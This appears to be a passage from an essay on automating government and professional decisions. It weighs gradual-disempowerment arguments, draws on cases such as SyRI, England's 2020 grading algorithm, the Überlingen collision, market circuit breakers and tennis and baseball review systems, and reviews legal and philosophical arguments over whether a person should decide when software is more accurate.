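In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises the objection that bears most directly on institutions. He complains that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, whereas in practice people organise, and changes provoke conflict that can redirect or reverse them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect AI companies to use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They would also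 reply that votes have counted partly because states needed voters for other reasons. Nobody can test that claim yet, because states still need people for nearly everything.

When Kulveit (2025) posted the paper on a discussion forum, Matthew Barnett raised a different question, whether a loss of human influence would be bad. He argued that the aristocracy also lost relative power as industry grew, and few people regret it. His point leaves open whether institutions will move that way.

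### Who can force a reversal

The case for lasting human governance depends on people outside the institution who can make automation difficult. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists voting, protest, civil disobedience and juries that refuse to convict as checks on the state, and union resistance, bans and shutdown mechanisms as checks on AI. Several of these checks have worked.

Courts and liability ended Robodebt. Its A$2.4 billion bill was far larger than the €1.65 million a year that the director of the benefits office could save, but the director may have moved on by the time a court rules. Elections matter because a minister can lose office over a scandal, as the Dutch cabinet did after the childcare benefits affair. Professional bodies control who may sign certain decisions and can take away a doctor's licence. Their members also want to keep their work, so they have a reason to resist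 automation even when it would help patients.

These forces can influence institutions even if they rarely succeed. A director who sees a small chance that a court will undo ten years of decisions may find it safer to keep people in charge. But these forces can also lead to merely formal approval, because a signature is the easiest way to satisfy a court or a profession that wants a person involved. The best evidence of what they can achieve comes from two systems that governments abandoned in 2020.

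### The Dutch court that stopped SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a legal instrument that let Dutch authorities combine their records to look for benefits, allowance and tax fraud. Software compared the combined records with a risk model and flagged people who seemed likely to be cheating. According to Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020), the responsible agency then received each person's score and data, and could examine the file, visit the home or hold a hearing to prepare a penalty.

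People thus investigated every case before anyone lost money. Opponents objected to the earlier stage, in which the government kept the risk model secret and applied the system in poor neighbourhoods, whose residents could fall under suspicion without knowing it. The Hague District Court's judgment of 5 February 2020 lists five organisations and two individuals as claimants, including a committee of human rights lawyers, two privacy groups and a national council that represents benefit recipients. The trade union federation FNV joined them. The American Society of International Law reports that Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief that warned of threats to the rights of the poorest.

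The court found that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* explains that the judges accepted the aim of detecting fraud as a "pressing social need" but held that a government which adopts new technology has a special responsibility to balance its benefits against the intrusion. The secrecy counted heavily against the state because, without more information, neither the court nor residents could check whether the model discriminated against poor people or migrants.

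The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. This was a clear victory for a coalition of lawyers, a union and benefit recipients, and it shows that a court can stop a system before a scandal ruins thousands of families. But the judgment required a better balance and more openness, which a new law could try to provide. It did not require a person to decide who deserves suspicion.

### England's exam grades

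When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams. Ministers still wanted pupils to receive grades and the overall results to resemble those of earlier years. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked schools for the grade that teachers thought each pupil would have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject.

Teachers are optimistic about their pupils, so Ofqual's model relied mainly on the ranking. It took the grades that a school's earlier pupils had received in the subject, adjusted them for how the current pupils had done in previous exams, and handed them out in rank order. Suppose a school has 20 pupils taking physics, and the adjusted grades include two As. The pupils ranked first and second receive them. The third receives a B, however good her written work was that year and however certain her teacher is that she would have earned an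 A.

Ofqual used teachers' grades for very small classes, where a school's past results meant little. Private schools have more small classes, so their pupils benefited more often from their teachers' optimistic grades.

Pupils received their A-level results, which determine university places, on 13 August. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. Scotland had just abandoned a similar scheme. The government in London had promised to allow appeals based on mock exam results, but Ofqual published the criteria for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them the same day. Pupils chanted against the algorithm outside the education ministry, lawyers prepared challenges, and members of the governing party complained. On 17 August the government gave every pupil the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. The head of Ofqual resigned a week later.

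People had taken part at every stage. Teachers supplied the rankings, and officials designed and approved the model. But this was human-assisted machine governance, because the software's output took effect by default and no teacher could change a grade afterwards. Public anger ended the arrangement in four days.

Robodebt lasted nearly three years after newspapers exposed it, much longer than the exam-grading model, probably because of who the victims were and how they found out. Hundreds of thousands of pupils learned their results on the same morning, knew others in the same position and could compare the model's grade with their teacher's. Many had articulate parents. A benefits claimant opens a letter alone, has nothing to compare it with and may assume that the mistake is hers. In the exam case, the government also had a replacement ready, since it had already collected the teachers'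 grades.

### Did the systems come back?

SyRI partly survived the ruling against it. In December 2022 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports revealed that Dutch authorities had kept using an adapted version of its methods in poor neighbourhoods after the ruling. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a broader law that lets public bodies pool and analyse data in partnerships against problems such as organised and financial crime. Opponents had nicknamed the bill "Super SyRI". The law has different purposes and its own safeguards, so it would be unfair to call it the same system, but the ruling clearly did not end the government's interest in linking data to find suspects.

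Ofqual has not used the exam model again. When exams were also cancelled in 2021, teachers set the grades and no algorithm adjusted them. The share of A-level grades in England that were A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38% under teachers' assessments in 2020, and it rose again in 2021. Exams came back in 2022, and by 2023 results were close to their 2019 level. Ofqual still uses statistics to keep standards steady from year to year, as it did before the pandemic. But the statistics help set the marks needed for each grade nationally, and a pupil's result depends on how well they do in the exam.

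England therefore went back to its earlier arrangement, as we would expect if that arrangement was stable. But it also still had its examiners, exam papers, markers and timetables. The Dutch authorities had no such arrangement to return to, and they still had the databases, the analysts and the political demand to find fraud.

### A change in what people count as justice

Public anger can restrain the use of machines only if people continue to mind what machines do. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) argues that using AI in courts may change those attitudes. It contrasts two kinds of justice that most legal systems try to combine. In "equitable justice", a judge uses moral discretion to fit the decision to the person, while "codified justice" emphasizes standard rules and equal treatment.

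AI is better at codified justice. It is cheap, treats similar inputs alike and at least looks impartial. As people get used to it, they may begin to see consistency as the main point of justice, and human discretion as a source of bias. That view would encourage further automation, which would strengthen the view. Re and Solow-Niederman also worry that the law could become harder to understand and focus more on what officials can record as data. People with no part in running the system might feel alienated from it, and comparison with machines could leave them disillusioned with human judges.

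Years of automatic decisions could effectively end a reviewer's discretion without anyone abolishing it, because using it would look like misconduct. In the benefits office, a reviewer might pay a late claim because the claimant was caring for a dying parent. Today a colleague may call that decent. After ten years of automatic decisions, an auditor could record the same payment as an unexplained deviation, and a claimant whose own late claim was refused could fairly call it unequal.

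The theory is somewhat plausible, since equal treatment matters and human discretion has sometimes been used badly. Dutch officials, for example, used theirs to give a girl a smaller grant because she could sew. But the theory is a prediction, and the exam protests do not fit it well. Ofqual's model was more standardised than the teachers' grades, yet the public preferred the grades. However, the protesters mostly complained that the model treated equally good pupils unequally, and they soon accepted the return of exams, which leave little to a teacher's discretion. Perhaps they objected more to a bad standard than to standardisation itself. Surveys repeated over several years, in places that automate and places that do not, could show whether attitudes change.

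### What each side predicts

The two accounts lead to different predictions about an office that has automated its decisions, and observers could check these predictions over five or ten years.

| | If institutions drift towards machines | If human governance holds |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | The number of people able to decide a case unaided keeps falling, and does not recover after a scandal | The number stops falling while the office can still replace the software, and rises after failures |
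| Override powers | The law keeps them, but reviewers use them less, even when independent tests find more errors | Reviewers use them more when tests find more errors, and less when they find fewer |
| Appeals | Software sorts and then decides a growing share, and reaching a person takes longer | A person who can change the result hears appeals within a fixed time, even during a surge |
| Reversals | A similar system returns within a few years, with the same default | The decision stays with a person through the next backlog or budget cut |

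Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's role in legal processes and policymaking, the complexity of legislation, and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes. The benefits office could publish simpler figures, such as how many of its staff have decided a claim without software in the past year.

Their larger claim is that governments will become less responsive as a smaller share of their revenue comes from people's work. That share can be measured, but it has to fall a long way before the prediction can be properly tested. Australia's aged care tool may offer an earlier test. If parliament lets assessors use their professional judgement again, the health department will have to decide whether to give them enough time to do so.

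## How have aviation, markets and sport settled the question?

The predictions about benefits offices will take years to test, but aviation, financial markets and professional sport already offer evidence. People in these fields have spent decades deciding when a machine's output should override a person's judgement. They chose different arrangements, and some have since changed their minds.

### Aviation and the Überlingen collision

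Air traffic controllers keep airliners apart by telling pilots what height and course to fly. Most airliners also carry a backup, the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which the United States made compulsory after a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986. TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when each will be closest. At cruising height, the crew hears "traffic, traffic" up to 48 seconds before the closest approach. If the danger remains, the crew hears an instruction to climb or descend, up to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The systems on the two planes coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

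On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens and noticed the danger late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. In the cockpit transcript published by the German accident investigators, the BFU, one of the Tupolev's crew says, "It says 'climb'", and another answers, "He is guiding us down". They followed the controller, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both planes descended and collided at 34,890 feet. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) records that all 71 people on board the two planes died.

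AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), an early account, put the alert before the controller's instruction. In the official order of events, the controller had already told the crew to descend when the alert contradicted that instruction, which makes their choice easier to understand.

The controller's instruction would have worked if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below. The planes would probably also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

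The rules had not settled which should prevail. The pilot James Albright (2012) writes that US regulations already required pilots to follow TCAS, but that International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) regulations did not cover this. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in very similar circumstances in January 2001. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the BFU found that ambiguity in the rules had led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret the procedures differently. It also criticised the Swiss air traffic company for poor training and safety management.

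ICAO changed its procedures in late 2003. Pilots must now follow the alert even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. The controller must not try to change the plane's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

This rule makes sense even if a controller's judgement is just as good, because TCAS can coordinate both planes within seconds. A controller has to speak to each crew in turn and may not know what alerts they have received. Once one crew follows its alert, the other crew's safest course is usually to follow its own. A reviewer at the benefits office who disagrees with the software is in a much easier position, because the claim can wait while a colleague looks at it.

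Controllers direct planes in ordinary flight, so people govern nearly all of each journey. In the last half minute before a possible collision, the arrangement becomes human-assisted machine governance, because the pilots work the controls but must follow TCAS's instructions except in an emergency. This arrangement has lasted more than twenty years, and some airlines have gone further by letting the autopilot carry out the manoeuvre. Airbus has offered this feature since 2009, and pilots can disconnect it.

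### Markets and limits set in advance

People on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange used to match buyers with sellers and could slow trading when a price moved strangely. Exchanges gradually replaced them with computers that match orders in fractions of a second. After that, a firm that asked a trader to approve every order would miss most of the prices it wanted.

A failure at the US broker Knight Capital shows how little a reviewer could do at that speed. In August 2012, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's faulty software sent more than 4 million orders to exchanges in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. A trader who took five seconds to read each one would have needed more than seven months, reading continuously. The company lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before trading opened, but nobody acted on them.

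On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling on bad economic news from Europe when, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner of the futures regulator, put the contracts' value at over $4 billion in his statement *Crash Cart*.

The firm had set the program to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute. The program would sell about 900 in the next. If high-speed firms then pass the same contracts back and forth, volume might rise to 100,000, and the program would sell 9,000, even though no more investors want to buy. A person selling by hand would probably have stopped when the price collapsed.

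The Dow Jones share index fell nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The fall ended after the futures exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds, during which buyers returned. In their final report, an extract of which was reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), regulators concluded that automated execution of a large sale can set off extreme price movements, especially if the algorithm ignores price. The causes remain disputed. The futures exchange denied that this sale had caused the crash, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders.

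The exchanges afterwards cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from their earlier level. They chose the 60% limit after the event, so someone who had bought shares at a 59% discount kept them, while someone who had bought at 61% did not. Regulators have since relied more on limits that traders know in advance. The market already had circuit breakers, which stop trading after a large fall, but the lowest limit was a 10% drop in the Dow. The current limits use the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close:

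| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes, if the fall occurs before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, if the fall occurs before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

For most of the day, a large company's shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. Brokers must also set automatic limits on the orders they send. That requirement was in force when Knight's software failed, and the regulator found Knight's limits inadequate.

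People in markets use their judgement mainly before and after trading. They decide how large a fall is dangerous, and software applies their decision. During a pause, traders can check their programs, cancel orders and decide whether to buy. Their role resembles that of someone over the loop.

The limits can be badly chosen. In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that paused trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after 7%. Because the two limits were so close, investors had reason to sell before the market closed. The breakers ended trading early on two of their first four days, and the regulator suspended them. The US market-wide breakers paused trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and the authorities kept them. But nobody can observe what prices would have done without the pauses, so the decision to keep the breakers is better evidence that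 they are tolerable than that they prevented a crash.

### Tennis, from challenges to full automation

Up to nine line judges used to call balls in or out at a professional tennis match, and the chair umpire could overrule them. In 2006 the men's tour began to let players challenge calls. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, settled each challenge, and a big screen showed the result. Officials still called every ball, but they knew that a challenge might publicly overturn their call.

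Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied how Hawk-Eye review changed tennis officials' calls in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*. Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could compare 109 matches without review to 589 with it. Without review, officials wrongly called "in" on about a quarter of the balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls was 4.1 points lower with review.

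A likely explanation is that the two errors had different consequences for officials. If Hawk-Eye reversed an "in" call during a rally, the challenger won the point. A wrong "out" call had already stopped play, so the umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players could argue about that too. Officials seem to have avoided wrong "out" calls because they could lead to this second argument. After a reversal, they also tended to avoid the same kind of mistake later in the match.

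Overall, officials were about as accurate as before. For balls within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a difference that could be due to chance. This is evidence against the fear that people take less care when a machine can correct them, at least when the correction is public and immediate. The shift between the two types of error is less certain than the main figures suggest, because tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the estimated shift fell by about a third and was no longer statistically significant.

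A similar shift could happen in the benefits office if caseworkers decided claims and only claimants could ask for a review. Claimants would not challenge overpayments, so a caseworker who disliked being reversed might approve more doubtful claims. Successful appeals would then fall even if the caseworker made as many mistakes as before.

Players' challenges also left most errors uncorrected. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls. Once cameras could call every ball immediately, tournaments no longer needed players to find the errors. Several removed line judges during the pandemic to keep fewer people on court. Wimbledon replaced its roughly 300 line judges in 2025, the year the men's tour made electronic calling standard. The French Open, where umpires can inspect the mark a ball leaves on the clay, kept its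 line judges that year.

The chair umpire can still step in when the system fails. During a Wimbledon match in July 2025, an operator accidentally switched off the tracking on part of Centre Court, and nobody told the umpire. He called two balls out himself, but when a third landed out and no electronic call came, he stopped the point and had it replayed. The player who should have won the point lost the game. Wimbledon then removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking. This prevents that mistake but does not make the umpire better prepared for other kinds of failure.

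### Baseball's appeal to the machine

In baseball, when a batter does not swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above the plate, and a ball if it did not. Strikes favour the pitcher and balls favour the batter. Major League Baseball players could not formally appeal these calls until 2026, when the league introduced the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) system. The umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge a call and have it decided by camera tracking. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right.

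Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, or 4.35 a game, and the cameras overturned 54% of the challenged calls, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. The overturn rate is a poor measure of how often umpires are wrong, because players challenge only calls they doubt. It also depends on how much players lose by failing. Players won 61% of challenges in the first three innings but only 40% in the ninth, which is usually the last. An unused challenge is worthless after the game, so players can risk one on a weaker case. For the same reason, if a benefits office made appeals easier, a smaller share might succeed even if its decisions had not improved.

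Players also leave many of the umpire's mistakes unchallenged. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines calls that were wrong by one to three inches and that a player could have challenged successfully. Batters challenged about 19–30% of them, and the fielding side about 31–65%. Players are professionals with an excellent view and a strong interest in the result, but they have only a moment to decide and cannot see the exact edge of the zone.

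The cameras seem to influence even the calls nobody challenges. Lee and colleagues found that in 2026 umpires moved the edge of the zone they called closer to the automated zone than expected from earlier trends. They wrongly called strikes on close pitches outside the zone 33% to 51% less often than in 2015–2025, depending on the type of pitch. They also treated famous and less famous players more alike. But the league redefined the zone that same season, so the study can't separate the effect of possible challenges from that of the new definition. After a call was corrected, umpires adjusted their calls for the rest of the game, but the researchers could not detect the adjustment in the next game.

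An umpire who tries to match the automated zone still makes each call, but the league has decided what counts as correct by programming the cameras, which took seven years. According to *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026), the rulebook defines the zone as a three-dimensional space that depends on the batter's stance. The engineers could not measure the stance reliably, so the automated zone runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. The league had tried upper limits between 51% and 56%, partly to see how each affected the amount of action in a game. It also replaced the three-dimensional space with a flat plane above the middle of the plate. Under the written rule, a curveball that just clips the space is a strike, but umpires rarely call it one, and players complained when the machine did.

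Wang and colleagues conclude that "enforcement technology itself constitutes what the rule is". This is persuasive for close pitches. The league has reportedly put the camera system's median error at 0.17 inches, and the Phillies catcher J.T. Realmuto told reporters that umpires dislike losing a challenge by less than a tenth of an inch. An umpire overruled by that margin may have been right about where the ball went, but the camera's ruling is final.

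The league also tested full automation, in which an umpire heard the system's call through an earpiece and announced it. In a 2024 survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% wanted umpires alone and 8% wanted full automation. The respondents worked in the top minor league, where teams had tried the system, according to Michigan Public. Fans also preferred challenges, although 23% supported full automation. One reason to prefer challenges to full automation is that a camera that called every pitch would make "framing" useless. Catchers take pride in this skill, which means receiving a pitch so that it looks like a strike.

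South Korea's professional league had similar technology but automated all ball and strike calls in 2024. Tennis used challenges for well over a decade before most tournaments abandoned them. Baseball's arrangement has lasted one season, so it may be a stage on the way to full automation. But its players have a stronger reason to defend it than tennis players had, because some catchers build careers on making umpires see balls as strikes, and no tennis career depends on deceiving line judges.

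### Which features matter

Aviation, markets and sport adopted machines for different reasons. Pilots have seconds to respond, and human traders would need to decide in fractions of a second. A tennis match could pause for every close ball, as it did for challenges, but cameras became more accurate than line judges and could call every ball without delay. The table compares these domains with three kinds of public decision.

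| Decision | Time available | Is there a right answer to check? | Cost of an error | Volume | Disagreement over aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision alert | Seconds | Yes, the planes must stay apart | Up to hundreds of deaths | Rare | Almost none |
| Trading order | Fractions of a second | For its size and price, but not for its wisdom | Usually small, occasionally enormous | Millions a day | Little about a single order |
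| Line or pitch call | A second or two | Yes, once the line or zone is fixed | A point or a pitch | Hundreds a match | Little, once the zone is fixed |
| Benefits claim | Days or weeks | For income, but often not for disability or intent | A family's rent, or money paid wrongly | Thousands a week | Some |
| Sentence | Usually weeks | No | Years in prison, or a further crime | A few a day for each judge | Deep |
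| New rule | Months or years | For some of its predicted effects | Falls on everyone the rule covers | Few | Deep |

The argument from speed hardly applies to welfare, sentencing or rulemaking. No deadline prevented Australian officials from checking payslips before they sent Robodebt notices. Hiring more staff would not have helped anyone read 1,500 orders a second, but it can solve the problem of volume if a surge of machine-written appeals puts a benefits office under severe pressure.

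Parts of a benefits claim can be checked against records. An address can be compared with the register, and a payroll record can show what the hotel cleaner earned in May. An office could reasonably automate these checks and let claimants challenge the results, as tennis did with line calls. No such check can settle whether the cleaner meant to deceive the office, yet MiDAS, the Michigan system, treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. Sentencing is even less like a line call, because judges who agree on every fact may disagree about what punishment is for.

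Even for checkable facts, an appeal protects people only if they can recognise an error. A batter sees the pitch, can challenge at once without filling in a form, and learns the result within seconds. A claimant gets a letter that may not mention the figure the software used. If professional batters challenge fewer than a third of the clear mistakes against them, a benefits office should expect claimants to find a smaller share of theirs. Tennis dealt with this by having cameras check every ball. The benefits office has no equivalent, since its software would be checking its own work against the same records.

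Limits set in advance transfer more easily, because nobody has to know the right answer in each case. Robodebt raised the number of cases about fifty-fold. A rule that paused the scheme after such a sharp rise would have forced someone to ask why, even if nobody had yet identified averaging as the cause. An office would still have to choose the limit well and give someone the power to keep the scheme paused.

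In aviation and sport, automation succeeded at applying rules that people had written. National representatives at ICAO gave TCAS priority over controllers. Regulators and exchanges set the 7% limit for share trading. Baseball officials tested several strike zones, consulted players and umpires, and settled on 53.5%, which the cameras then applied to every batter. Because people chose the rule in each case, these examples offer little support for letting software write a regulation.

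## Should a person decide even if the machine is more accurate?

Tennis replaced most of its line judges because cameras were more accurate and could call every ball. A benefits claimant, however, may want more from a decision than a correct result. Suppose the benefits office's software improves until it is wrong in 2% of claims, while experienced caseworkers who decide alone are wrong in 5%. If the office handles 100,000 claims a year, leaving the decisions to caseworkers would mean 3,000 more wrong decisions each year. Anyone who still wants a person to decide has to explain what claimants would gain from it.

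### Does American law stand in the way?

Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue in *Regulating by Robot* that US agencies could use machine learning to make many decisions under existing law. Congress may give an agency power to make rules if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and courts have accepted a principle as loose as acting in the public interest. A machine-learning system needs an exact statement of what it should maximise, so they think it would pass this test easily. Courts distrust delegation to private firms because firms have interests of their own, but an algorithm optimises for the goal that officials set. They compare it to a thermometer, since an agency that uses one to decide how cold stored fish must be has not given the thermometer its authority.

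The comparison works better for checking someone's income than for judging whether she meant to deceive the office. Coglianese and Lehr also write that people keep ultimate control as long as an official must sign a rule. That may satisfy a court, but the councillors in Kingsland had the same control over ordinances that ChatGPT wrote.

For decisions about individuals, the main test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A court weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how much it would fall with more procedure, and the cost to the government. Accurate software strengthens the agency's case on error and cost. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court let the government end disability benefits after reviewing only the paperwork, and noted that appeals had reversed just 3.3% of decisions. Later courts accepted a reversal rate of 4.4% and rejected one of 50%, but disagreed about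 the rates in between. One called 18.96% a "slight" risk, while another considered 11.67% high.

As Coglianese and Lehr point out, reversals don't capture errors in cases that were never appealed, so a court that looks only at reversals will underestimate the error rate. A rate of 2% measured this way looks safe by these standards, but the true rate is higher.

They also concede that *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) may still rule out automated decisions to end welfare benefits, because it gave recipients the right to appear in person before the official who decides. Part of their argument relied on courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a doctrine the Supreme Court ended in 2024. An agency that claims a statute allows software to decide must now persuade a court that this is the best reading.

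### Officials who disagree with each other

Two caseworkers may read the same late claim and reach opposite decisions. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, calls such unwanted variation "noise". It leads to unequal treatment, because the claimant's income depends on which caseworker handles the file. An algorithm that applies a fixed formula removes this variation.

Officials can also be biased without noticing it. Sunstein's lecture *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes research by Kleinberg and others on American bail decisions. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom an algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to return to court. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were lenient with dangerous people accused of minor offences and harsh with safer people accused of serious ones.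 Other research found that judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed in their police photographs. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

Those last figures are estimates of what would happen if the algorithm decided, not of what happens when a judge sees a score and then decides. In the Dane County trial, showing judges a score made no clear difference to outcomes.

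Consistent software also repeats its errors. If it counts the hotel cleaner's job twice, it will do the same to her colleagues, and applying again will not help any of them. Caseworkers who varied in their judgement would have caught some of these errors. The software could therefore make fewer mistakes in total but concentrate them on the same people. But a programmer who learns of the mistake can correct it for everyone at once, which is much harder with 47 caseworkers. Sunstein accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination and may lack local knowledge, but argues that well-built ones are still a promising way to reduce discrimination.

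### A right to a well-calibrated machine

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) considers four reasons for giving people a right to have a human decide their case. A human decision might be more accurate. It might let the person affected take part and hear reasons. Machines might fail to consider the individual or to reason properly. Their spread might also harm society, for instance by shifting power. Huq concludes that none of these reasons justifies a general right. He adds that people always take part in a machine decision at some point, if only by designing the system, so the dispute is about when they take part.

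Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would also protect due process, privacy and equality. In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if, for example, 10% of the claims it rates as 10% likely to be valid really are valid. Huq's right is broader than that, but even perfect calibration in this sense would not prevent wrongful refusals. Suppose a perfectly calibrated tool gives 1,000 claims a 10% chance of being valid and the office refuses them all. Then 100 of those people were entitled to the money, and the cleaner may be one of them.

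Huq replies that any way of deciding produces errors, and that individual appeals can add to them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives his example of exam grades. Appeals make the grades less accurate if they come mostly from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades, and reviewers mistakenly raise those grades. He would rather reviews focus on how the tool performs overall.

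That is a good reason to audit the tool but not to refuse the cleaner a hearing, because a payroll record can settle whether she has one job or two. One of Huq's own examples supports giving her one. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

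Huq is closer to his opponents than his title suggests, because he would not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict or where a decision involves a moral judgement. Under his proposal, an office could automate the check on the cleaner's income, but probably not a finding that she had been dishonest.

### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

The most developed objection to machine decisions grants that they may be better. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, adapts it from an argument about rule by experts. If good results are what make a government legitimate, and some people know best how to achieve them, it seems that those people should rule. The philosopher David Estlund rejects this because the reasons for using power over people must be ones they can understand. Danaher applies the same thought to software. He argues from two premises:

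- Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
- Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.

This reliance therefore threatens legitimacy, however good the results. Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space. The workers know this saves room but cannot find anything without the software's directions. He fears that public institutions will come to work the same way.

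The answer depends largely on how well people need to understand a decision. *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2018) argues that an agency can meet public demands by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Danaher thinks this is not enough, because the state treats people subject to coercion as moral equals only if they can examine the factors that produce the results. The cleaner's case supports Danaher's view, since she can correct the mistake only if the office tells her that the software found two employers.

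Danaher's second premise is weaker. A short program that adds up income and compares it with a limit is easier to follow than a caseworker's impression of someone's honesty. Many benefits claimants also had little part in decisions even when officials made them all. The argument is therefore strongest against complex models that learn from data, especially when trade secrecy protects them. Danaher does not want to abolish such systems, which can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss and may treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. But he doubts that society can keep these advantages without losing some participation and understanding.

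### Judging the person, and answering to the public

The computer scientist Reuben Binns makes a different argument in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), based on individual justice, the idea that each case should be decided on its own merits and not by generalising from others. A model trained on past claims can only generalise from them. Green draws on Binns to argue that decisions which call for ethical and contextual judgement therefore need a person. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that relying on what can be counted changes the nature of the decision. For example, if the form has no box for the months a claimant spent with a dying parent, the office decides a different question from the one she wanted answered.

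Caseworkers also generalise, and one who has met many dishonest late claimants may distrust the next. Their freedom to consider the whole person leaves room for arbitrary treatment, as in the early years of Dutch student grants. Language models weaken part of the argument too, because they can process a letter about a dying parent that would not fit in any box on a form. But someone still has to decide whether caring for a parent should excuse a late claim, because past cases can show how often officials excused it but not whether they were right to.

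In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that good results do not by themselves justify power over people. Those who hold power must also follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to use it, and members of the community must be able to tell that they do. Anyone who uses a computer system to govern therefore owes the public as a whole an explanation of it, in addition to any explanation owed to the person affected.

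An agency could argue that it meets this duty by publishing who approved the system, what goal it serves and how it performed in tests. If that is right, Lazar's argument does not require a person to decide each case. Having a person decide is also not enough to meet the duty. Dutch officials investigated everyone SyRI flagged, but the government would not tell the public how the system's risk model worked.

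### Are officials any easier to understand?

Defenders of automation answer all three arguments by pointing out that people are opaque too. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, describe the brain as a complex neural network and say government already runs on the algorithms implicit in human decisions. They think officials should ask, case by case, whether a human or a machine works better. The research on police photographs supports them. A judge who jails an unkempt defendant will probably cite the charge and may sincerely believe it was the reason.

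Some software is easier to examine than a person. The cleaner's adviser could remove the duplicate employer, run the claim again and see whether it is approved, whereas a caseworker can't forget one fact and decide afresh. But this test works only if the office allows it and has kept the version of the software used to refuse her claim.

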